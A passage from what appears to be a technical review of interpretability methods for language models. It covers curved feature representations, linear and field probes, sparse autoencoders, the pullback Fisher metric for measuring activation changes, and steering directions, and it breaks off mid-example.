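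If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best-fitting single linear probe outputs 2.0, 0.8, 1.2, 3.0, 4.8, 5.2 and 4.0 for Monday through Sunday. It puts Monday between Wednesday and Thursday, despite a respectable $R^2$ of 0.66.

Yes-or-no questions are easier because the wave a probe outputs around the circle exceeds any given threshold on one unbroken arc. A single probe can therefore separate one half of the circle from the other, Monday from the other six days, or the weekend from the working week, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. Seven probes, one pointing at each day, identify every day perfectly if the probe with the highest output determines the answer. Seven unrelated directions could give the same result, so this accuracy alone does not show that the days form a circle.

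A single linear probe can read some curved features exactly. For example, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) reads $t$ from points on the corkscrew $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$. But curvature can lower accuracy by bringing points closer together. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) proves that for two groups on a sphere, a linear probe's accuracy depends on the chord between them, not the arc. On the weekday circle, days three apart are separated by a chord of 1.95 and an arc of 2.69. With noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, the best linear probe would tell two such days apart 84% of the time. If the circle were unrolled into a straight line, the probe's accuracy would be 91%.

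A nonlinear probe might not recover the difference. In this example it could not, because the noise moves activations off the circle as well as along it, and the linear probe is already the best possible classifier for the two days. A nonlinear probe can improve more on a linear one when the variation stays on the curve.

### Why extra dimensions help

The weekday loop in Mistral 7B also weaves up and down, and the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts such ripples. A ripple adds coordinates such as $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, and a probe can use these to build more complicated functions of the angle. For seven equally spaced days, the effect is:

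| Coordinates available | Dimensions | Best $R^2$ for the day's number | Separate arcs one probe can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos\theta, \sin\theta$ | 2 | 0.66 | 1 |
| and $\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta$ | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| and $\cos 3\theta, \sin 3\theta$ | 6 | 1.00 | 3 |

In six dimensions, one probe can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because each added dimension makes another function available to a weighted sum. Modell and colleagues described the same effect for powers of a value. The effect also helps explain how a single probe could predict Claude's character count so well even though the count follows a twisting curve.

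The extra functions are more sensitive to noise if the ripples are small. If a ripple is half as large as the main circle, a probe needs weights twice as large to produce the same output from it, and these weights also double the noise in the output.

The last row of the table also shows why a perfect fit can be uninformative. With seven points in six dimensions, a linear probe can fit any seven numbers, so it could fit a scrambled order of the days as well as the real one. A linear probe in $d$ dimensions can fit any labels for $d + 1$ points unless the points lie in a space with fewer dimensions. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so perfect accuracy on a few hundred training examples means very little.

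In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, probes for bracket nesting depth reached at least 99% accuracy on their training data but only 53–57% on new data, where guessing would give 9%. Probes for indentation and table column were more than 94% accurate on new data in all three models.

Testing on new data catches this kind of overfitting, but it does not establish that a representation is simple. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe could also read an image's properties from a rich enough set of random nonlinear functions of the image. When a probe is accurate, then, the properties could account for most of the activation, or they could be readable from a small part of a much larger curved structure. In six image models tested on computer-drawn pictures, training had produced more structure than random functions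 would have, but much less than the first case requires. The structure that the probe ignores can affect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

### A language model that estimates a mean

Most features of ordinary text have no exact numerical value to compare a probe with. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers from 0 to 999, each drawn from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and standard deviation. Each number is a single token, so they could compare the model's output distribution directly with the one they had sampled from. After about 100 numbers, the two were close.

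Sarfati and colleagues then varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The activations traced a smooth, strongly curved path. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200, with the mean at 500, gave a second curve roughly perpendicular to the first. They found similar curves in other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

Sarfati and colleagues estimated the activation for a new mean and standard deviation by adding the shift along one of the two curves to the shift along the other, but the estimates missed the true average activations. This is evidence against treating every activation as a sum of separate contributions, at least if the mean and the standard deviation are the features.

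At every layer, Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the nine means apart, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15, the last layer, compared with 0.11 for guessing. A probe trained only to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 also worked on nearby pairs of means, but it got worse on pairs further from 300 and 350.

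This failure is expected if the direction of "larger mean" turns along the curve, but it is not conclusive. Even on a straight line, a probe with a fixed threshold between 300 and 350 would fail to distinguish 400 from 450, because both lie above the threshold. The plots of the activations are more direct evidence of curvature.

Sarfati and colleagues used the same set-up to test steering. They took last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 and tried to produce a mean of 500 without changing the standard deviation. The usual steering vector is the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. Adding half of this vector moved the output's mean to 500 but made the distribution much wider. When they moved along a spline through the average activations for the means in between, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

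The comparison somewhat favours the spline, which used averages for seven intermediate means, while the straight line used only the two ends. If the model's scores at both ends followed the bell curve exactly, there would be no widening, because averaging them would give a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. The widening probably comes from the normalisation step before the scores, or from numbers far from the mean, where the scores need not follow the bell curve.

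The model also produces wide outputs when its input changes. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the input numbers from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the output adjusted quickly, whereas a simple average of every number so far would still have been 392 after 300 new numbers. The spread of the output first widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight path may therefore lead to activations that resemble the model's response to conflicting evidence, rather than to ones it could never produce.

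Steering by adding the difference between the probes' weight vectors for 700 and 300 also increased the spread of the output. When Sarfati and colleagues instead followed a smooth path through the weight vectors, the spread stayed roughly constant, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Probe weights are the wrong kind of object to add to an activation, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that they can be almost perpendicular to the direction that represents the feature.

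An independent reproduction recovered the curves, the probe accuracies, the local transfer and both steering results. Even with the original code, it did not match the published figures for how well a probe's weights can be estimated from those of its neighbours. The main findings seem solid for this model and task, but the task is unusually tidy, and Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that features of ordinary language are harder to place on a numerical scale.

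### Three ways to recover more than one direction

The nine weight vectors in Sarfati and colleagues' classifier are more informative together than separately. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) introduced linear field probes to study such families. An ordinary linear probe turns an activation into one number. A linear field probe has a vector $\Psi(z)$ for every value $z$ of a feature, so each activation gives a whole function,

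$$f(z) = h^\top \Psi(z).$$

In the experiment with random numbers, $f(z)$ is the score for each candidate mean. To fit such a field, a researcher labels activations with values from across the range and trains a classifier with one weight vector per value. The researcher can then compare the vectors by cosine similarity to see whether they change smoothly from one value to the next. A classifier for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons could be just as accurate, but its vectors would not progress this way.

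Yocum and colleagues prove that the shape traced by $\Psi(z)$ determines which functions of $z$ an activation can express in this way. For example, if the vectors form a circle around the origin, every $f(z)$ is a single wave. For Claude's character count, Gurnee and colleagues trained a similar family of 150 probes, one for each count. The probes were typically off by 5 characters, and six dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in their weight vectors.

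The probe vectors can form a different shape from the activations. On the corkscrew above, the activations curve through three dimensions, but the probes for different values of $t$ can all point along the same axis. The shape also depends on how the probes were trained. Sarfati and colleagues reported that their probe vectors spread over more dimensions in later layers, then over fewer in the last layer. In the reproduction, probes trained with a different optimiser spread over few dimensions at every layer.

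The Manifold Probe, which Modell developed for activations that contain many overlapping features, estimates the curve of the activations themselves. To find the functions of $z$ that are easiest to read from labelled activations $(x_i, z_i)$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\|w\|^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\,dz.$$

The first term measures how badly a linear probe predicts $f$, and the other two penalise large weights and sharp bends. The method also requires $f$ to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect but useless solution. On a weekday circle, the first two functions would be a sine and a cosine. A second regression finds a direction $u_k$ for each function $f_k$, and the estimated curve is

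$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$$

For the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, the most readable function was almost identical to the year, so an ordinary probe would have found it. The method also found functions that an ordinary probe for the year would miss. After Modell rotated the first five to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Their $R^2$ on new titles was only between 0.34 and 0.44, so the reading for any one title is rough. For places in the United States, many of the functions identified individual states.

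Modell then added $100\,\hat\phi(z)$ to the activations of 1,400 titles to make the model give a chosen release year. This raised the probability of an answer within two years of the target, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, but had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Success also varied a lot with the target year. The factor of 100 makes these steps much larger than the estimated curve, so the experiment is better evidence that the curve's directions affect the answer than that activations have to stay on the curve.

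A third method, supervised multidimensional scaling, is the search that Tiblias and colleagues used to compare candidate distances between labels. If $d_{ij}$ is the candidate distance between two labels and $W$ is the fitted projection, the stress on new examples is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2},$$

which is 0 for a perfect match. Because the method only compares candidates, it cannot discover a shape that nobody has proposed.

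Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the part of the activation that the projection found. They added noise to that part at the date's last token in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy on questions about the dates fell even when the noise affected only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise in later layers did less damage, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

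### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

The three methods above need labels, so they only work for features a researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of vectors without labels, and researchers had hoped that each vector would represent one concept.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues describe three ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In "capture", one small group of vectors, no more than the curve has dimensions, rebuilds the whole curve. In "shattering", different vectors cover different stretches, with almost no overlap. In "dilution", many partly redundant vectors overlap, and no small group can rebuild the curve.

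In the first experiment, autoencoders were trained on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. They captured the shapes best when they used about four vectors for each activation. With fewer vectors, the shapes broke into pieces, and with more, they were diluted.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They found dilution when they rebuilt each curve from a growing number of vectors, because quality kept improving well past the number of dimensions that the curve occupies. The autoencoders still preserved the curves, but split each one across several vectors. On the curve for calendar years, some vectors were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade. Someone examining one of these vectors alone would have little reason to suspect that it was part of a timeline.

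Fragmentation could explain two known problems with sparse autoencoders. If a vector covers only a short stretch of a curve, adding more of it pushes an activation off the curve, which might be why steering with single vectors is often unreliable. Many ways of dividing a curve are also equally good, so two training runs can produce different dictionaries. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them directly.

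To reassemble a curve, someone has to work out which vectors belong together. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the cosine similarity of the vectors, which Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circle, is a poor guide. Vectors that span a plane can be perpendicular, and vectors for distant parts of a curve need not be similar. They instead look at which vectors are active at the same time, using the Ising model from physics. If $s_i$ is 1 when vector $i$ is active and −1 when it is not, the model is

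$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $b_i$ accounts for how often vector $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if vectors $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after controlling for the other vectors. Strong couplings of either sign suggest a shared curve, since the pieces of a shattered curve are rarely active together.

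In a test with three vectors each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly, but cosine similarity did not. The method also found an unlabelled group that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. However, nine vectors is a small test, and cosine similarity did find circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Bhalla and colleagues regard regrouping as a workaround until there are autoencoders designed for curves.

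Regrouping can succeed only if the pieces respond in an orderly way. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* found that in two Gemma-2 models, 6 to 12 of 20 vectors responded selectively to the size of numbers, but none became steadily more or less active as the numbers grew. Their responses were too erratic to form an ordered family.

### When a family of probes is enough

Curvature is not much of an obstacle to reading a known feature with linear probes, because a researcher can train one probe for each value. Seven probes are enough for an exact weekday circle, and nine distinguished the means in Llama 3.2 1B with 99% accuracy. A monitoring system that only has to detect a particular value may not need any information about the curve.

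The reply depends on having the right labels. A family of probes needs examples of every value, or at least of values close enough together to interpolate between. The examples must also vary in other ways, so that the probes do not learn a different feature. A short program can label any amount of text with character counts, and databases list release years. Modell's method avoids dividing the years into classes, but it needs a lot of labelled data. Supervised multidimensional scaling also needs a meaningful distance between labels. For a feature such as how sarcastic a remark is, someone would first have to choose a scale.

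A family of probes is also a weaker basis for measuring distance. The probes' accuracy does not depend on the order of the values, so any information about distance has to come from comparing the weight vectors. Those vectors describe how to tell values apart, and they can lie on a straight line when the activations do not, as the corkscrew shows. A researcher who wants to measure the distance between two activations, or move from one to the other, also has to estimate the curve of the activations.

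## The pullback Fisher metric: distance as change in the model's output

The pullback Fisher metric measures a step in activation space by how much it changes the model's output. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it at a single activation, without labels or a fitted curve. A curve fitted to activations depends on the examples a researcher collected and labelled.

### From an activation step to a KL divergence

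At the last layer, the activation $\lambda$ gives each token $y$ the score $\lambda^\top\gamma_y$. If $A(\lambda)$ is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, then

$$\log P(y\mid\lambda) = \lambda^\top\gamma_y - A(\lambda), \qquad A(\lambda) = \log\sum_{y}\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma_{y}).$$

Now take a step $\Delta$. Substituting the predictions before and after it into the formula for KL divergence gives

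$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = A(\lambda+\Delta) - A(\lambda) - \Delta^\top\bar\gamma,$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. So far the formula is exact. For a small step, expand $A$ around $\lambda$. The first derivative of $A$ is $\bar\gamma$, so the terms proportional to $\Delta$ cancel and the leading term is quadratic:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta, \qquad H = \sum_y P(y\mid\lambda)\,(\gamma_y-\bar\gamma)(\gamma_y-\bar\gamma)^\top.$$

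The matrix $H$ is the Fisher information metric written in last-layer coordinates. It is also the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by the probability the model currently assigns it. Park, Choe and Veitch built their causal inner product from a similar covariance, but they gave every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so their inner product is the same for every prompt.

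$\Delta^\top H\Delta$ is the variance of the change in the tokens' scores, weighted by each token's probability. If a step raises every token's score by the same amount, this variance is zero and the probabilities don't change.

For an activation $h$ at an earlier layer, the later layers turn a small step $v$ into a step of about $Jv$ at the last layer, where $J$ is their Jacobian. Substituting $Jv$ for $\Delta$ gives

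$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, v^\top G\, v, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

The KL divergence that a small step causes is about half the step's squared length under $G$, the pullback Fisher metric. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for the intermediate layers of language models and shows that its error shrinks with the cube of the step's size. It also shows how to build the metric one layer at a time. If $B$ is the Jacobian of layer $\ell+1$, then $G_\ell = B^\top G_{\ell+1} B$, so a step's length under $G_\ell$ equals the length under $G_{\ell+1}$ of the step it causes one layer later.

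For Llama 3.1 8B, $G$ would have almost 17 million entries at every activation. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026), which uses such metrics in generative models, describes them as requiring a great deal of computation. But computing the length of a single step $v$ does not require the whole matrix. Differentiating the model's computation in the direction $v$ gives the change in every score, and the variance of those changes is the squared length, $v^\top G v$.

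### Two tokens and two coordinates

Suppose an activation has coordinates $(x, y)$, and the scores of the only two possible tokens differ by $3x + 0.1y$. If the first token has probability $p$, the metric is

$$G = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

At even odds, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. A step of 0.1 along $x$ changes the score difference by 0.3, and the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.011, which agrees with the exact value to three decimal places. For the same step along $y$, the formula gives a KL divergence 900 times smaller, although both steps have the same Euclidean length. The step $(0.1, -3)$ has a Euclidean length of about 3, but its length under $G$ is zero because its two effects on the score difference cancel.

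When the first token's probability rises from 50% to 99%, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.0099. Every step then produces about 25 times less KL divergence, which makes it about 5 times shorter under the metric. The ratio between directions stays the same, so a step along $x$ still produces 900 times as much KL divergence as a step along $y$.

### Why the Fisher metric and not another

The same construction would work with other metrics on the outputs, such as the Euclidean distance between two lists of probabilities. The usual reason for preferring the Fisher metric is Chentsov's theorem, which concerns the effect of splitting an outcome into parts.

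Suppose a program tosses a coin whenever the model writes "Friday" and, on heads, changes it to "friday". The coin has nothing to do with the model, so two output distributions should be as far apart after this change as they were before. If each probability $P(y)$ changes by a small amount $u_y$, the squared Fisher length of the change is

$$\sum_y \frac{u_y^2}{P(y)}.$$

If "Friday" has probability $p$ and that probability changes by $u$, it contributes $u^2/p$ to the squared Fisher length. After the split there are two outcomes, each with probability $p/2$ and a change of $u/2$, so together they still contribute $2 \times (u/2)^2/(p/2) = u^2/p$. The contribution to the squared Euclidean length, however, falls from $u^2$ to $u^2/2$.

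Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric is the only one that every such split leaves unchanged, apart from a constant factor. Picozzi sketches the argument. When all outcomes are equally likely, nothing distinguishes one from another, so the metric must treat them alike, which determines it up to that constant. Other distributions reduce to this case. Splitting the second outcome in half, for example, turns probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 into three equal thirds. This works for every distribution whose probabilities are fractions, and continuity extends the result to the rest. Softmax outputs belong to a class called exponential families. For this class, *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) argues that a more limited requirement is more natural than the original one.

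The theorem treats tokens as interchangeable labels, which is a weakness when their meanings matter. If "large" and "purple" are equally likely, moving a little probability from "big" to "large" covers the same distance as moving that amount to "purple". Picozzi acknowledges that describing movement between different sets of tokens would also require a distance between the tokens themselves.

Chentsov's theorem is not the reason that $G$ avoids the dependence on activation coordinates, either. Any metric pulled back from the output has that property. If an invertible matrix $A$ turns every activation $h$ into $Ah$ and later weights compensate, the Jacobian becomes $JA^{-1}$ and the metric becomes $A^{-\top}GA^{-1}$. A step $v$ becomes $Av$, and its squared length is

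$$(Av)^\top A^{-\top} G A^{-1} (Av) = v^\top G v,$$

the same as before.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers first pulled metrics back through neural networks in work on image generation. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a few latent coordinates, and a decoder turns them back into an image. The latent coordinates have no natural unit, and equal steps can change the image by very different amounts. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) therefore measured a latent step by the change in the decoder's output. Its metric was $J^\top J$ for the decoder's average image plus a similar term for the decoder's uncertainty.

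One test sorted handwritten digits into clusters without using labels, with perfect clusters scoring 100%. Replacing Euclidean distance with distance under the pullback Fisher metric raised the score from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9.

*Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) treats the decoder's output as a probability distribution and replaces Euclidean distance between images with the Fisher metric. This extended the method to discrete data, where the earlier approach did not work.

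In both cases the shortest paths stayed near the data because the researchers had designed their decoders to make this happen. A standard network's estimates of its own uncertainty were unreliable in regions without training data, so the researchers used components that become more uncertain as the latent point moves away from the data. This made paths through empty regions longer, and geodesics went around those regions. Language models have no such component, so their geodesics under $G$ can pass through activations that no prompt produces, as in the network with the circular road.

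### Distances between distant activations

$G$ gives the length of a short step from one activation. For two activations that are far apart, a researcher can apply the metric at one end to the whole difference between them, average the lengths from the two ends, add up the lengths of short steps along the straight line between them, or search for the shortest path, which is a geodesic.

The choice can matter a great deal. In the two-token network, going from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ raises the first token's probability from 50% to 99.8%. The four methods give:

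| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Metric at the start only | 3.00 |
| Metric at the end only | 0.30 |
| Average of both ends | 1.65 |
| Sum along the straight line | 1.47 |
| Geodesic | 1.47 |

The last two agree because the probability rises all the way along the line. In general, the straight line is at least as long as the geodesic, and the geodesic is at least as long as the Fisher–Rao distance between the two output distributions, which is also 1.47 here. If the output changes in one direction and then back again along the line, the line's length includes both changes.

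Geodesic distance can also be zero between different activations. In the two-token network, $(0,0)$ and $(1,-30)$ both give even odds, and so does every point on the line between them. The distance between these two activations is therefore zero, which is correct if only the output matters.

To find a geodesic, Arvanitidis and colleagues take a flexible curve with fixed ends and adjust it until the sum of the KL divergences between successive points is as small as possible. This avoids computing $G$, but the search is still large in a space with thousands of dimensions. A straight line may be good enough in some networks. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that straight lines in latent space were close to geodesics in variational autoencoders trained on two sets of real images. The experiment on prompts below gives some reason to doubt that this holds for language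 models.

### Predicted and measured changes

Picozzi compared the predicted divergence, $\tfrac12 v^\top G v$, with the measured divergence in 99 cases, using small steps at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the depth of 11 language models from six families. Picozzi computed the metric before each step and fitted no constants. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

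This is a good check on the calculation, but the formula must hold for small enough steps in any smooth network. A second test is more informative because Picozzi did not set the size of the steps. Picozzi deleted individual sparse-autoencoder features from activations in layer 12 of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and measured how much the output changed. Over 303 deletions, the metric's prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature before deletion.

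Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, tested larger changes, and applied the metric to whole prompts. They wrote messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, chose 200 of them, and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token with another whose vector was similar. This gave 10,200 prompts for each of two models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 small. For every pair of prompts within a family (a message and its 50 versions), they measured the divergence between the model's predictions for the first token of its reply, averaged over both directions. They then checked which distances put the pairs in the same order. These are the average rank correlations within a family:

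| Distance between prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher, metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, along the straight line | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Euclidean distance between probabilities, pulled back along the straight line | 0.81 | 0.86 |

In one message, "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen reply in French. Of the 50 replacements, this one changed the output most. It ranked 32nd by Euclidean distance and 2nd by the Fisher length of the straight line.

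The last row of the table shows that most of the improvement comes from measuring a change by its effect on the output. Chentsov's theorem singles out the Fisher metric for measuring that effect, but in this experiment it added only 0.03 to 0.05 over a simpler metric.

The experiment is also a hard test for Euclidean distance. The replacement tokens were all near neighbours of the originals, so the distances between prompts hardly varied. The standard deviation within a family was about 15% of the average distance for Qwen and 19% for GPT-2. A test with both small and large edits would probably have given Euclidean distance a higher score.

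Cavanagh and colleagues measured distances between input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens before its first layer, so $J$ covers the whole model. Their results don't show how well the method would work on activations halfway through a model, where most steering and probing take place.

A point halfway between two embeddings does not correspond to any token, and the models were unusually sensitive there. A typical step was about four times as long near the middle of the line as at its ends in GPT-2, and about 1.6 times as long in Qwen. The length of the line therefore depends partly on the model's response to inputs it never receives, and a path around the sensitive region could be shorter. This did little harm to the ranking of edits. When Cavanagh and colleagues measured 40 of the Qwen families in ten segments instead of five, the correlation rose from 0.83 to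 0.87.

### Steps that matter only later

A model asked which day comes four days after Monday might start its answer with "The answer is". Just before it writes "The", its activation may already contain "Friday". Changing that to "Saturday" would barely affect the probability of "The", so $G$ would give the change almost no length, even though it would make the answer wrong.

There can be many such directions. A nine-token message has 9,216 embedding coordinates in Qwen3-0.6B, but the final activation that determines the next token has only 1,024. Changes along at least 8,192 independent directions therefore have zero length under $G$. Some of these changes may affect later tokens, and others may affect nothing.

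A direction can also have zero length at one point even though a large step along it changes the next token. If the first of two tokens outscores the second by $x^2$, where $x$ is the position along the direction, the derivative at $x = 0$ is zero, and so is the metric. A step to $x = 2$ still raises the first token's probability from 50% to 98%. Wang and colleagues note that zero length under $G$ rules out an effect only up to second order.

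The most direct remedy for the problem of later tokens is to measure the change in everything the model might write. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the corresponding metric is

$$G_{\text{seq}} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[J_t^\top H_t J_t\big].$$

Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian from the activation to the final activation at the $t$-th token of the reply, $H_t$ is the Fisher matrix for that token, and the average is over replies the model might give. In the example, the length of the change from "Friday" to "Saturday" now comes from the token after "The answer is". This requires more computation and a decision about how many tokens to include.

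Nobody seems to have tested this remedy thoroughly. Picozzi summed divergences over whole reference texts to measure the side effects of steering, but built the metric from predictions at the end of each prompt. Cavanagh and colleagues list a metric over several reply tokens as future work.

Measuring the change in a late activation instead of the output distribution takes less compute. If $J_m$ is the Jacobian from the current activation to layer $m$, the metric $J_m^\top J_m$ measures a step by the Euclidean length of its effect at that layer. The late activation may still carry information for tokens further ahead. But this again assumes that Euclidean distance is meaningful, now at layer $m$, where a few large coordinates can dominate the distance and parts of the activation may have no further use. For a model that writes long answers, the sequence metric seems better when there is enough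 compute for it.

### Near-certain predictions

It is partly reasonable for the Fisher metric to shrink lengths when the model is confident. If a model gives a token 99% probability, a small change in its scores will rarely change what it writes. But the metric stretches changes in probability at high confidence. A shift of a tenth of a percentage point adds about 25 times as much squared distance at 99% as at 50%, though it takes a much larger change in the scores to produce that shift at 99%.

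The metric can be inaccurate for larger steps. In the two-token network, an activation at $(2,0)$ gives the first token a probability of 99.8%. If the activation moves to $(0,0)$, the metric at the start predicts a KL divergence of 0.044. The true value is 0.68, about 15 times as much, because the first token's probability drops to 50%. A researcher using only the metric at $(2,0)$ would wrongly conclude that the activation was far from any important change in the output.

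Adding up lengths along the path solves this problem, because the steps become longer as the prediction becomes less certain. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) found that the Fisher metric was largest along the boundaries between classes in a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Much of the length of a path from one class to another therefore comes from the part near the boundary.

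Another option is to measure changes in the scores themselves, which do not level off as the probabilities do. But this gives a token with almost no chance of appearing as much weight as a likely one, and Qwen3-0.6B assigns scores to about 152,000 tokens.

### A different metric for every prompt

Because of attention, the same activation can have a different $J$, and a different $G$, in two prompts. The Fisher distance between "Monday" and "Tuesday" therefore depends on the prompt. It might be large in a question about dates and close to zero in a request to translate an unrelated sentence.

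A fixed distance would make it easier to map a model's concepts, but it would hide a real difference in how the model uses them. A more practical restriction is that Cavanagh and colleagues draw their straight line between two prompts position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens. To measure the distance between a prompt and a paraphrase that is one token longer, someone must first decide which tokens correspond.

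For steering changes that have to work on many prompts, Picozzi averaged the metric over four reference prompts. A direction then has zero length only if it has zero length in all four. Confident predictions have small metrics, so the average mainly describes the prompts on which the model is unsure, unless a researcher rescales the metrics first. In the two-token network, for example, if two prompts give the same Jacobian, one where each token has a probability of 50% contributes 25 times as much to the average as one where a token has a probability of 99%.

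### Checking a distance by the thing it measures

Picozzi tested a distance based on output change by comparing it with output change, as did Cavanagh and colleagues, so some agreement is guaranteed. Cavanagh and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the output distribution with the final activation. In that version, the metric pulled back from Euclidean distance on the final activation best predicted Euclidean change in that activation. The best metric thus depended on the target, and a high correlation cannot establish that change in next-token probabilities is the right thing to measure.

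The straight-line length is also an inefficient way to compare prompts. It takes six passes through the model with derivatives for each pair, while computing the exact divergence takes only one ordinary pass per prompt, to get the output distributions. Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the high correlation as evidence that local effects add up to the overall change rather than as a faster test for chatbots.

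External tests would be more convincing, such as checking whether the metric computed from the first token predicts changes in the rest of the reply, or predicts which edits people would judge to have changed the answer.

The practical case for $G$ is that it gives the length of every small step from an activation, while comparing outputs directly covers only the steps someone has run. A fair test of this advantage uses only the metric at the original message to predict which edits will change the reply most. For GPT-2, the metric's rank correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. For Qwen3-0.6B, it was 0.22, compared with 0.21. Cavanagh and colleagues partly attribute the poor result for Qwen to the size of the edits, because replacing a whole token moves the input beyond the region where the metric at the original message is accurate.

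## Choosing a steering direction with the Fisher metric

The pullback Fisher metric gives the length of every small step from an activation, so researchers can also use it to choose a step. Many steps raise a probe's score by the same amount, and some change the rest of the output far less than others.

### Why a probe is not a step

Moving an activation by $\delta$ changes the score of a linear probe with weights $q$ by $q^\top\delta$, so the weights convert a step into a change in score. A common way to steer with a probe is to add a multiple of its weights to the activation, so that $\delta = tq$, which uses the weights as the step itself. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch. Similarly, a price list and a shopping basket both have one number for each product. Multiplying each price by its quantity and summing gives the bill, but adding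 prices to quantities makes no sense.

Adding a probe's weights to an activation can steer two equivalent networks in different directions, because weights and steps respond differently to a change of coordinates. With weights $q = (1, 1)$, the activation moves equally along both axes. Stretching the first axis fourfold changes the equivalent probe's weights to (0.25, 1), and adding these has the same effect as a step of about (0.06, 1) in the original network.

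A metric $G$ converts the weights $q$ into the step $G^{-1}q$. Adding $q$ itself is the same as taking $G$ to be the identity. In the residual stream, the architecture fixes Euclidean lengths up to a common scale, so adding $q$ gives a definite direction, though not necessarily a good one.

This objection does not apply to the most common steering vector, which is already a step because it is the difference between two average activations. Wang and colleagues also note that any direction that raises the score could have been produced by some metric, so it means little to say that a method "assumes" one. It is more useful to compare how long each step is under the Fisher metric.

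### The cheapest step for a given effect

Suppose a researcher wants to raise the score by $\rho$ and change the output as little as possible. For small steps, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\,\delta$, so the problem is to minimise this cost while keeping $q^\top\delta = \rho$. At the minimum, no small adjustment that leaves the score unchanged can lower the cost. This requires $G\delta$ to be a multiple of $q$, so $\delta$ must be a multiple of $G^{-1}q$. The required score then fixes its length:

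$$\delta^* = \frac{\rho\, G^{-1}q}{q^\top G^{-1}q}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{\rho^2}{2\,q^\top G^{-1}q}.$$

For example, let $q = (1,1)$, $\rho = 1$ and

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

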